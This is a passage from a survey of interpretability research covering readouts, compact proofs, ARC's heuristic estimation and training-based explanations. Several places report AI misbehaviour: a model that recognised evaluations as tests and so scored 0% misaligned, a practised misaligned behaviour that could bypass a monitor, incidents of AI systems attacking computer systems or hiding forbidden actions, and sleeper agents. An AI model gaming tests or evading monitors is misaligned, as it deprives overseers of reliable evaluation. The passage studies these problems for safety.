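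The strongest check on any of these readouts is to intervene on the original model. If an oracle's output indicates that the model represents its situation as a test, researchers can remove the corresponding direction and see whether the behaviour changes, as Anthropic did with the J-lens. This catches readouts that are false or irrelevant to behaviour, but it works only when the readout is specific enough for researchers to predict a change.

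### Two teams change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided that results of this kind were a better use of its time than complete reverse engineering. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on "proxy tasks" with an objective result. Their leading example is a steering vector. Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic researchers repaired the evaluation by subtracting a vector for this awareness, which raised the rate to about 8%, and they did so without knowing how the model recognises a test.

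The team's experience with sparse autoencoders also influenced the decision. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders reconstruct activations for a given sparsity, but lower error didn't show what the autoencoders could be used for. Tasks with a measurable outcome were more informative. For example, the team expected probes built on a few autoencoder features to perform better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't. Nanda and colleagues accept that ambitious reverse engineering might succeed with more time and investment, and they don't call it useless.

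One commenter on the post replied that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be for. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods have extra overhead, so if researchers judge them against less demanding methods that ignore a model's internals, work will survive because it beat those methods, not because it produced understanding. That is a real risk, though the autoencoder work shows that a field can also spend a long time optimising a number that measures neither understanding nor usefulness.

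Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team had mainly aimed to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how these interact. It now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, together with studies of model cognition at several levels of abstraction. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also cites incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such an incident often need to know what the model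 was "thinking" when it acted, and they may be able to learn this from a readout without fully explaining the mechanism.

### What a mechanism adds

Knowing what a model represents now may not be enough to predict what it will do next. For example, Gao and colleagues studied a bracket circuit and predicted from its mechanism that it would have trouble with long lists. A probe for list depth could be perfectly accurate on short lists without revealing this problem. Similarly, the two "green" features in Claude could be told apart only by their connections to later features.

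The J-lens misses part of the processing, which is another reason to study mechanisms. The workspace paper acknowledges that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might become automatic and bypass the J-space, just as line breaking does. A monitor that relied on the lens would then miss it. Cammarata also wants to study the network's own mechanisms, and thinks AI agents could now run the necessary experiments on neurons and circuits in very large numbers.

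None of this makes readouts less useful for monitoring, because a monitor only has to detect a problem on the current input. Knowing the mechanism matters more for predicting how a model will behave on inputs nobody has tried. For example, Gurnee and colleagues used their account of the counting heads in a deployed model to find that "@@" disrupts line breaks. But line breaking is a narrow behaviour with a known right answer, and a disposition such as deceptiveness may have no mechanism compact enough to trace in the same way.

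## Deriving behaviour from the weights without a human-readable account

An explanation too large for anyone to read could still be useful if a computer could work with it. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes explanations of this kind. The center's researchers think an explanation may have to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would take the explanation as input and calculate how the network behaves. Nobody would have to identify what any neuron or direction does, so entanglement would not by itself prevent the calculation.

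### Proofs about small transformers

A proof is the most familiar kind of formal explanation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes it possible to prove its accuracy in fewer steps. They trained 151 one-layer transformers without MLPs to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, which the models did with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

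Running a transformer on all 64⁴ possible sequences, about 16.8 million, proves its exact accuracy. This requires no understanding of how the transformer works, but the computation soon becomes infeasible for larger models. Gross and colleagues had also worked out how the transformers do the task. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower number, then copies what it attends to.

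One shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. To cover the sequence 5, 9, 20, 7, it is enough to check sequences that end in 7, have 20 as their largest number and contain at most one other number, either 5 or 9. If the transformer gets all of these right, it must also get the original sequence right. Even shorter proofs replace some of the weight matrices with simple approximations.

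| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to check fewer cases | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without allowing for quantities that barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first shortcut cut the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Further shortcuts lowered it much more. Among proofs of similar length, the guaranteed accuracy was higher when the approximation was closer to the transformer's real weights, so researchers can also use the guarantee to grade an explanation.

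The main obstacle was error with no known structure. Researchers who ablate the unexplained parts of a network usually set them to zero or to an average, but a proof has to allow for the most harmful values they could take. If 100 errors are each 1 or −1 at random, their sum is typically about 10 in size, but it could be as large as 100. Gross and colleagues could approximate the product of the matrices that control attention with little error. When they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude too large, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation for why such errors don't build up. Interference between features in superposition could be one source of these errors.

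Later work used proofs to compare or support explanations that people had to find first. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned rival accounts of the same networks into proofs and found that its own account gave better accuracy guarantees with shorter proofs. For a substantial fraction of the networks, the guaranteed accuracy was close to the true accuracy. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) used a proof to support its account of an MLP that earlier work on modular addition had left unexplained.

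*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to remove that step. It derives a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs many layers from one set of latents. The possible error grows from layer to layer:

error(ℓ) ≤ K(ℓ) · error(ℓ − 1) + new error at layer ℓ

K(ℓ) is the largest factor by which layer ℓ can stretch the distance between two activation vectors. If it were 2 for every layer, ten layers could multiply an early error by about 1,000. The method does not yet give a meaningful guarantee for a whole model.

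Part of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron, so the error partly measures entanglement. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the feature with the largest input to a neuron supplied on average only 30% of the total size of the features' inputs. Penalising the other features while training the crosscoder raised this share to 60%, and the crosscoder reconstructed the activations almost as accurately. The model had not changed, so some of the apparent entanglement came from the choice of features.

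### Estimates instead of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center funded Gross and colleagues' project but considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that the absence of structure is especially hard to prove. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although treating the digits as random gives that answer immediately. A heuristic argument starts from the assumption that there is no structure until someone finds some, and its conclusion can always be revised.

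*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a hypothetical algorithm that would work this way, called a heuristic estimator. The estimator, written G(Y | Π), takes a precisely defined quantity Y, such as a network's average output, and a set of arguments Π, and returns a best guess at Y based on those arguments.

Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. With no information about the digits, the expected value of each is 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the second digit is 4 brings it back to 90. After proofs for all 20 digits, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

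A good estimator should respect proofs, so that if Π proves that Y lies between two limits, the estimate does too. Its errors should also be unpredictable from the arguments it has already received, since otherwise it should have corrected them. Christiano and colleagues express the simplest version of this as

G(Y − G(Y | Π) | Π) = 0

They have not found a general estimator with all the properties they want. In one of their test problems, meeting a related accuracy requirement exactly is computationally intractable, at least for the simplest type of estimator.

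Heuristic estimation also differs from sampling, which assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes ten bits and returns 0 or 1, and a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0. Someone tests 100 of the 1,024 possible inputs, and the network returns 1 every time. A sampling estimate of the average is 1. A heuristic estimate is, counterintuitively, 100/1,024, or about 0.1, until someone supplies an argument connecting the tested inputs to the rest. ARC wants an estimate that does not assume good test results extend to untested inputs, since a network might behave well in tests only because it recognises them.

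Knowing a network's structure can also greatly reduce the number of runs needed for an estimate. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one catastrophe. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes only about three million runs, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸. ARC calls estimates based on structure "mechanistic", although it has no formal definition of the word.

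ARC also proposes a way to score explanations that doesn't depend on whether a person finds them clear. The score is the number of bits needed to specify the explanation plus the number of bits of surprise that remain given the explanation. In ARC's example, a circuit with eight binary inputs always returns "true". Without an explanation, the surprise is 256 bits, one for each possible combination of inputs. A partial explanation is that the last gate is an "or", which returns "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs. This lowers the total to about 107 bits. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the other half, which takes 23 bits to specify and leaves no surprise. By this standard, even a lookup table is a good explanation if nothing scores better.

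### One ReLU unit

A single unit shows how one can calculate an average without running any inputs. Suppose the input z to a ReLU unit follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Since the ReLU turns negative inputs into zero,

mean output = s/√(2π) ≈ 0.40s  
mean squared output = s²/2

The second formula holds because the mean of z² is s², and the positive values of z contribute half of it. Subtracting the square of the mean output from the mean squared output gives a variance of about 0.34s².

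Suppose a unit in the next layer receives the output of one such unit minus the output of another, with s = 1 for both. The difference has a mean of zero. If the two outputs are unrelated, their variances add up to 0.68, so the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.83. If we treat the difference as normally distributed, the first formula gives a mean output of 0.83 × 0.40, or 0.33. The same steps can be repeated for each remaining layer.

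Correlations can make this estimate badly wrong. In each row of the table, the first two units have the same means and variances.

| Inputs to the first two units | True mean output | Estimate without covariance | Estimate with covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Always equal | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Always opposite | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Equal inputs give equal outputs, which cancel. With opposite inputs, the difference between the outputs is z. Tracking the covariance between the two outputs corrects both estimates. This tracking does not help in the first row, where the error arises because the difference is not normally distributed (it is exactly zero a quarter of the time). A sum of many weakly related terms is usually much closer to normal, so the method should work better in wide layers.

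### Beating sampling on random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this calculation to whole networks using cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with means and covariances. Third-order and higher cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from normal. The algorithm takes a particular network's weights, starts from normally distributed inputs, and passes every cumulant up to some order K from layer to layer.

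For K = 2, multiplying by a weight matrix W changes the statistics as follows:

mean → W · mean  
covariance → W · covariance · Wᵀ

The algorithm then calculates each unit's mean and variance after the ReLU with formulas like those above. For two different units, it multiplies their covariance by the average slope of each unit's ReLU, which is ½ when the input has a mean of zero. A covariance of 0.1 between such inputs with s = 1 becomes 0.025, close to the exact value of 0.026. This approximation would be poor for strongly correlated units, but in a random network of width n, covariances between different units are typically around 1/√n. When Wu and colleagues removed the separate variance calculation and a related correction, the error no longer shrank as the network got wider.

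Sampling takes about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each to reach a squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm takes about n/ε² operations, about n times fewer than sampling. The theorem covers random weights, polynomial activation functions and values of ε² no larger than about 1/n². It does not establish how wide a network has to be before the advantage appears.

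They therefore also tested ReLU networks of width 256. For the same amount of computation, the algorithm's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. The algorithm did especially well on rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples require, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about one in 5,695.

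The method does badly when the network is deep or narrow. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can even increase the error. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for L hidden layers of width n, the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, whereas the error from sampling does not grow with depth. If so, when K is 3, the limit on the squared error is 4,096 times as large at width 16 as at width 256 for networks of the same depth. All these comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current code often takes longer to run than sampling, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026).

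These results show that one can predict an average accurately without first dividing the network into functional parts, even though every unit affects every unit in the next layer. They do not explain a learned ability, because these networks have not learned anything.

### Why trained networks are harder

Mike Winer, one of Wu's co-authors, describes the general strategy in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) as breaking a frightening object into pieces that cannot conspire. Checking neurons one at a time would not be enough, because deceptive behaviour can depend on how neurons interact. The pieces must also be independent, as far as anyone can tell. ARC's approach therefore still needs a kind of separability, but between the terms of a calculation rather than between parts with separate functions.

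Training can destroy that independence. In a random network, low-order cumulants contain most of the useful information, but in a trained one, a few high-order cumulants may matter a great deal. A layer of 256 neurons has about 183 million different fourth-order cumulants, so an algorithm cannot track all of them in a large model. ARC hopes to give the algorithm "advice" that identifies the important ones.

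ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any weights, some explanation no longer than roughly the size of the network allows a mechanistic estimate at least as accurate as sampling with the same computation. The conjecture as first stated allowed the explanation to contain the answer, so ARC now requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

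Finding the advice from the finished weights may be impossible. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in this way, examining them would not help. A similar problem arises if a training procedure tries a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. That average may be high by luck, with no structure in the weights to explain it, but a record of the search would show why the network was chosen. For these reasons, ARC wants to build the advice during training, updating it as the weights change.

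This approach mostly does not work yet. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer where only the final weights are trained, but had not solved the problem. Winer wrote in June 2026 that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it in an estimate. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their guarantees apply only to random networks.

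In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC that year, says he thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which in the case of a neural network means training the network. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%.

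### Right answers for unusual reasons

ARC mainly intends to use this approach to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, then train the model to lower that estimate. A second use is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an output that looks good but arises for an unusual reason. Suppose a model approves loans, and an explanation of its behaviour in training traces the approvals to income and debt. If a new approval depends instead on a strange string of characters in the applicant's address, the output looks normal, but the explanation does not account for it. A detector could flag the approval even if nobody had anticipated that string.

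The hard part is defining "the same reason". Every new input differs from the training data in some way, so the detector must distinguish a new mechanism from an ordinary variation of an old one. According to Winer, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly put it aside while it works on explaining why models perform well. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports initial evidence that its interaction measure could help detect anomalies in sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. This tests one statistic on models with a planted behaviour and does not provide a general definition of an unusual reason.

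### Prediction without understanding

An obvious objection is that such an estimator would give predictions without understanding. In a network of width 256, a single layer has 32,896 distinct covariances, and reading them would not tell anyone what the network has learned. By contrast, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to test the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation that researchers have already found by other means, so there is still an account for a person to read.

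ARC replies that someone who understands a model should be able to predict its behaviour. A summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the matching sampling principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. An explanation captures something about how a model works if it correctly predicts when the model's accuracy will fall on unfamiliar inputs. It may capture very little if it predicts nothing, even if it is easy to read. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release could find a reliable probability of catastrophe more useful than a diagram of a circuit.

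An estimator can estimate only quantities that people have defined precisely. To estimate the probability of catastrophe, someone must first write a program that recognises catastrophic outputs and specify which inputs the model will receive. A person who understood the mechanism might notice a danger that this program does not detect. ARC also does not require the estimator to verify the advice it receives, because some true facts about how training selected the weights have no short proof. People would then be relying on advice that they could not read and the estimator could not check, so their confidence would have to come from the procedure that produced the advice.

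## Explaining a network by how it was trained

The Alignment Research Center wants to follow a network through training because its structure may be hard to see in the finished weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, have a simpler reason for studying training. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can understand those lines. After training, the same network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, at least for now, we should explain a network by its architecture, objective, learning rule and data, and they recommend the same approach for brains. Such an explanation doesn't refer to the network's parts, so it works even when those parts are entangled.

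### A short recipe and a long result

The argument for explaining a network by how it was trained has four premises: the training recipe is compact, the trained network is not, understanding requires a compact description, and knowing the recipe helps people predict and change the trained network.

The training recipe is compact only if we leave out the data. ImageNet, a collection of photographs used to train many image classifiers, has over a million images. Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody could convey such a dataset by describing its contents, but they think people can understand the process that turns data into a network. However, the same code produces very different networks from different data, so the compact part of the explanation leaves out most of what is particular to a trained network.

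Lillicrap and Kording argue that trained networks have no compact description, and they illustrate this by comparing two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a comparable list for Go, where any small set of rules leaves much room for improvement. They also note that, as of 2019, researchers could not readily compress an ImageNet classifier below about 100,000 parameters, and that people couldn't understand the compressed networks. They think this is because the world is full of arbitrary facts. No general principle implies, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that clowns often hold them.

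This is a strong argument about the network as a whole, but failed attempts at compression don't prove that compression is impossible. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge this and suggest that researchers look for a proof.

The premise that understanding requires compactness applies to human understanding. Lillicrap and Kording allow that a superhuman intelligence might understand a network that no person could. An algorithm, such as a heuristic estimator, could also use an explanation that no person can read.

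### One behaviour at a time

Particular behaviours of a network can have short descriptions even if the network as a whole does not. Two sentences can explain how to look up a word in a dictionary, but a one-page summary of the dictionary would lose most of the definitions. Similarly, a network's knowledge of balloons may be incompressible even if the mechanism that retrieves it is simple. Short descriptions of the bracket-counting circuit in a sparse model and the line-breaking heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly predicted failures, although neither would help anyone rebuild the model.

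Lillicrap and Kording set a harder test. They think a useful "intermediate language" for describing networks would let programmers write a powerful network without training it. Cammarata and colleagues' handmade curve detectors passed a small version of this test, covering only ten neurons of an image classifier.

Some single behaviours may still be incompressible. Choosing a move in Go, for example, may draw on nearly everything a Go network has learned. Even choosing "her" after "The princess lost" involved 150 components of a small language model. Lillicrap and Kording expect good models where the environment is simple, as with the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head moves, but not where it is complicated, as in image recognition. Line breaking is a simple behaviour of a model that learned from very complicated data, so it is an exception to a strict division by domain.

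### What changing the recipe reveals

How a network was trained can explain a behaviour even when no one knows which part of the network produces it. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) reviews evidence that image classifiers rely too much on texture and too little on shape. Training on images that keep the objects' shapes but vary their textures weakens this bias. The bias therefore comes at least partly from the data, and an engineer can reduce it without knowing which neurons are responsible.

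But the effects of changing how a network is trained are not always obvious. Training on images with one kind of visual noise makes a network more robust to that kind but, according to Lindsay, not to other kinds.

Engineers can also change how a network is trained to make it easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues hope to scale up sparse training until they have a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3.

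Some behaviour is similar across many training recipes. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares language models' predictions with simple heuristics, including how common a word is, how often it follows the previous four words, and how close its meaning is to the context. Early in training, the models' predictions increasingly follow word frequency. Later, frequency matters less and the preceding words matter more. After at most the first 128 training steps, the heuristics explain at least half of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. That is a lot for such simple heuristics, but the unexplained variance may reflect most of the abilities people want explained.

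### Two networks from one recipe

Two networks trained by the same recipe can also differ in ways that matter. Suppose a network computes

output = w₁a + w₂b

and has to return a, but a and b are always equal in the training data. Any weights that add up to 1 then give perfect answers. Gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount, because their inputs are the same, so the difference between them never changes. If the random starting weights are 0.3 and −0.3, training ends at 0.8 and 0.2. If they are −0.3 and 0.3, it ends at 0.2 and 0.8. Both networks have zero training error, but given a = 1 and b = 0, one returns 0.8 and the other 0.2.

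From the recipe, we can infer that such differences are possible, and even how common they should be, but we can't determine which of the two networks we have unless we also know the starting weights or inspect the final ones. This is a serious limitation for a developer, who has to decide whether one particular network is safe to release.

Larger networks vary too. For example, the two copies of Olah and colleagues' toy network had similar useful weights but unrelated interference weights. So the training recipe may explain what the copies have in common but not the accidents that make one of them fail on an unusual input.

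### Learning mechanics

In the two-weight network, a little mathematics predicted the result of training exactly. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues that a mathematical theory of realistic training is now emerging, and calls it learning mechanics. Researchers know a network's architecture, data, objective and learning rule, and can record every weight at every step, so on this view the obstacle is complexity rather than missing information. The theory aims to predict coarse quantities, such as average performance on new data, instead of the path of each weight.

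One of the paper's examples is a 2014 result by Saxe and colleagues about deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions. The data for such a network divide into modes, each pairing an input pattern with an output pattern. A mode's strength s measures how much the two patterns vary together. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances, and the starting weights line up with the modes, the network learns each mode independently.

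With two layers, the network's version of a mode has strength a = w₁w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the mode's weights in the two layers. If training takes very small steps, the weights change at the rates

dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a)  
dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a)

and if they start out equal,

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow while a is small, then speeds up, and stops as a approaches s. Starting from a₀, the network has half learned the mode at time

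t = ln(s/a₀ − 1) / 2s

If a₀ is 0.01, a mode of strength 4 takes about 0.75 units of time to reach half its final strength, and a mode of strength 1 takes about 2.3. When the network has half learned the stronger mode, the weaker one has reached only about 4% of its final strength.

The formula predicts what the network will learn first, and when, without identifying any hidden units. Each mode corresponds to a direction in the hidden layer and may be spread across every unit, but it behaves as a separate part during training. Real networks are nonlinear, and nobody has a comparably general solution for them, but they also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

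A single number in the training setup can also affect whether a network's neurons form recognisable groups. In one example, a network of 200 ReLU neurons learned to imitate a network of three, with the larger network's output multiplied by a fixed number α. When α was 0.1, the neurons' weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three original neurons, so an investigator could sort them into meaningful groups. When α was 30, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved. The learned function consisted of many tiny changes, and the neurons looked almost the same as before training.

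Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because the individual atoms don't matter. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains can be described this way, because atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and keep traces of its past for the animal's whole life. Learning mechanics nevertheless uses the analogy for very wide networks, where theorists can track the distribution of neurons instead of each one. This is reasonable for predicting how fast a network learns, but such a summary would leave out the specific facts the network has learned.

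The paper compares learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. It predicts that each will support the other, and doesn't propose the theory as a replacement for looking inside networks. It also says the theory should leave out some details, because a complete description would be as complicated as what it describes.

### Watching structure form

Researchers can also measure a network's internal structure repeatedly during training. One measure is susceptibility, which *Structural Inference* (2025) applied to small language models. It shows how a component, such as an attention head, affects the prediction of a particular token in a particular context. The researchers consider many small changes to the weights, giving more weight to changes that hardly raise the overall loss. In simplified form,

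susceptibility = −covariance of (rise in overall loss from changing the component) and (loss on the token − overall loss)

Suppose two equally likely changes to a head raise the overall loss by 0.1 and 0.3, and raise the loss on one token by 0.2 and 0.8. The token's loss rises by 0.1 and 0.5 more than the overall loss. The covariance between these differences and the increases in overall loss is 0.02, so the susceptibility is −0.02. A negative value means that damage to the head hurts this prediction more than average, which suggests that the head supports it. A positive value suggests that the head works against it.

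In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) tracked susceptibilities in a transformer with three million parameters, two layers and no MLPs. Each token in context has 16 susceptibilities, one for each attention head. They used UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar points close together, to plot these lists of 16 values at several stages of training.

After 900 training steps, different kinds of token were mostly mixed together. Later, tokens that complete a repeated pair, such as the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat", moved away from the others. This happened as the model formed its induction circuit, a known group of attention heads that predicts such repetitions. Spaces and line breaks also split off into a "spacing fin", which Wang and colleagues link to a previously unnoticed mechanism for counting these tokens. Finding something new is better evidence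 for the method than recovering a known circuit, although the mechanism is prominent partly because of how this model's tokenizer handles spaces.

UMAP can distort distances, so it is important to check the numbers behind the picture. At step 900, 98.8% of the variance in the susceptibilities lay along a single direction, in which the heads all support a token or all oppose it. By the end of training, that direction accounted for 95.2%. The remaining share, which contains the differences between heads, had grown fourfold, as we would expect if the heads were specialising. But most of the variation still involved all the heads together.

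Wang and colleagues trained three more copies with different starting weights and data orders. The pictures developed very similarly, with some differences. This similarity supports the idea that the recipe determines the main kinds of structure, at least in a tiny model. The copies could still differ, as in the two-weight example, in ways that appear only on inputs unlike the training data.

Researchers also have to choose the components whose susceptibilities they measure. Any subset of the weights can be a component, and Wang and colleagues chose attention heads.

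### Circuits that live and die together

Training might help define a network's components. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, November 2026) explores the idea that a circuit is whatever training selects as a unit, so that its pieces "live together, die together". CarolusRenniusVitellius had earlier thought of circuits as competing under something like natural selection, with their exact boundaries a detail to settle later. The essay treats what a circuit is as the main problem.

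The comparison with natural selection is loose, because gradient descent has no population of rival networks and changes all the weights at once. But the equations for the deep linear network show how joint selection could work. Gradient descent changes w₁ in proportion to w₂ and w₂ in proportion to w₁, so the two weights strengthen each other. Separate paths to the same output, with strengths a and b, compete because the updates to both are proportional to s − a − b. Once one path supplies all of s, the other stops growing. In this network, defining circuits by joint selection would correctly identify each mode as a unit, even a mode spread over every hidden neuron.

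The definition is harder to apply elsewhere. Two independent modes with the same strength and starting point grow at the same rate, so researchers who looked only at timing would count them as one. They could distinguish the modes by retraining the network on data where only one is useful, but doing this for every suspected pair would take a lot of compute in a large model.

According to the essay, the theory's predictions also depend heavily on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment, and the obvious choices seem inconsistent. The environment could be the training data alone, or it could include all the other circuits, but then we can't specify one circuit's environment without already knowing the others. The essay calls its own synthesis incomplete.

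Shared weights are also hard to explain by their training history. In Olah and colleagues' example, a single weight of 2 doubles two different features. If doubling one feature stopped helping on the training data, training would still preserve the weight because doubling the other helped. Both functions would remain, so researchers could not tell from the weight's history that they had ever been separate.
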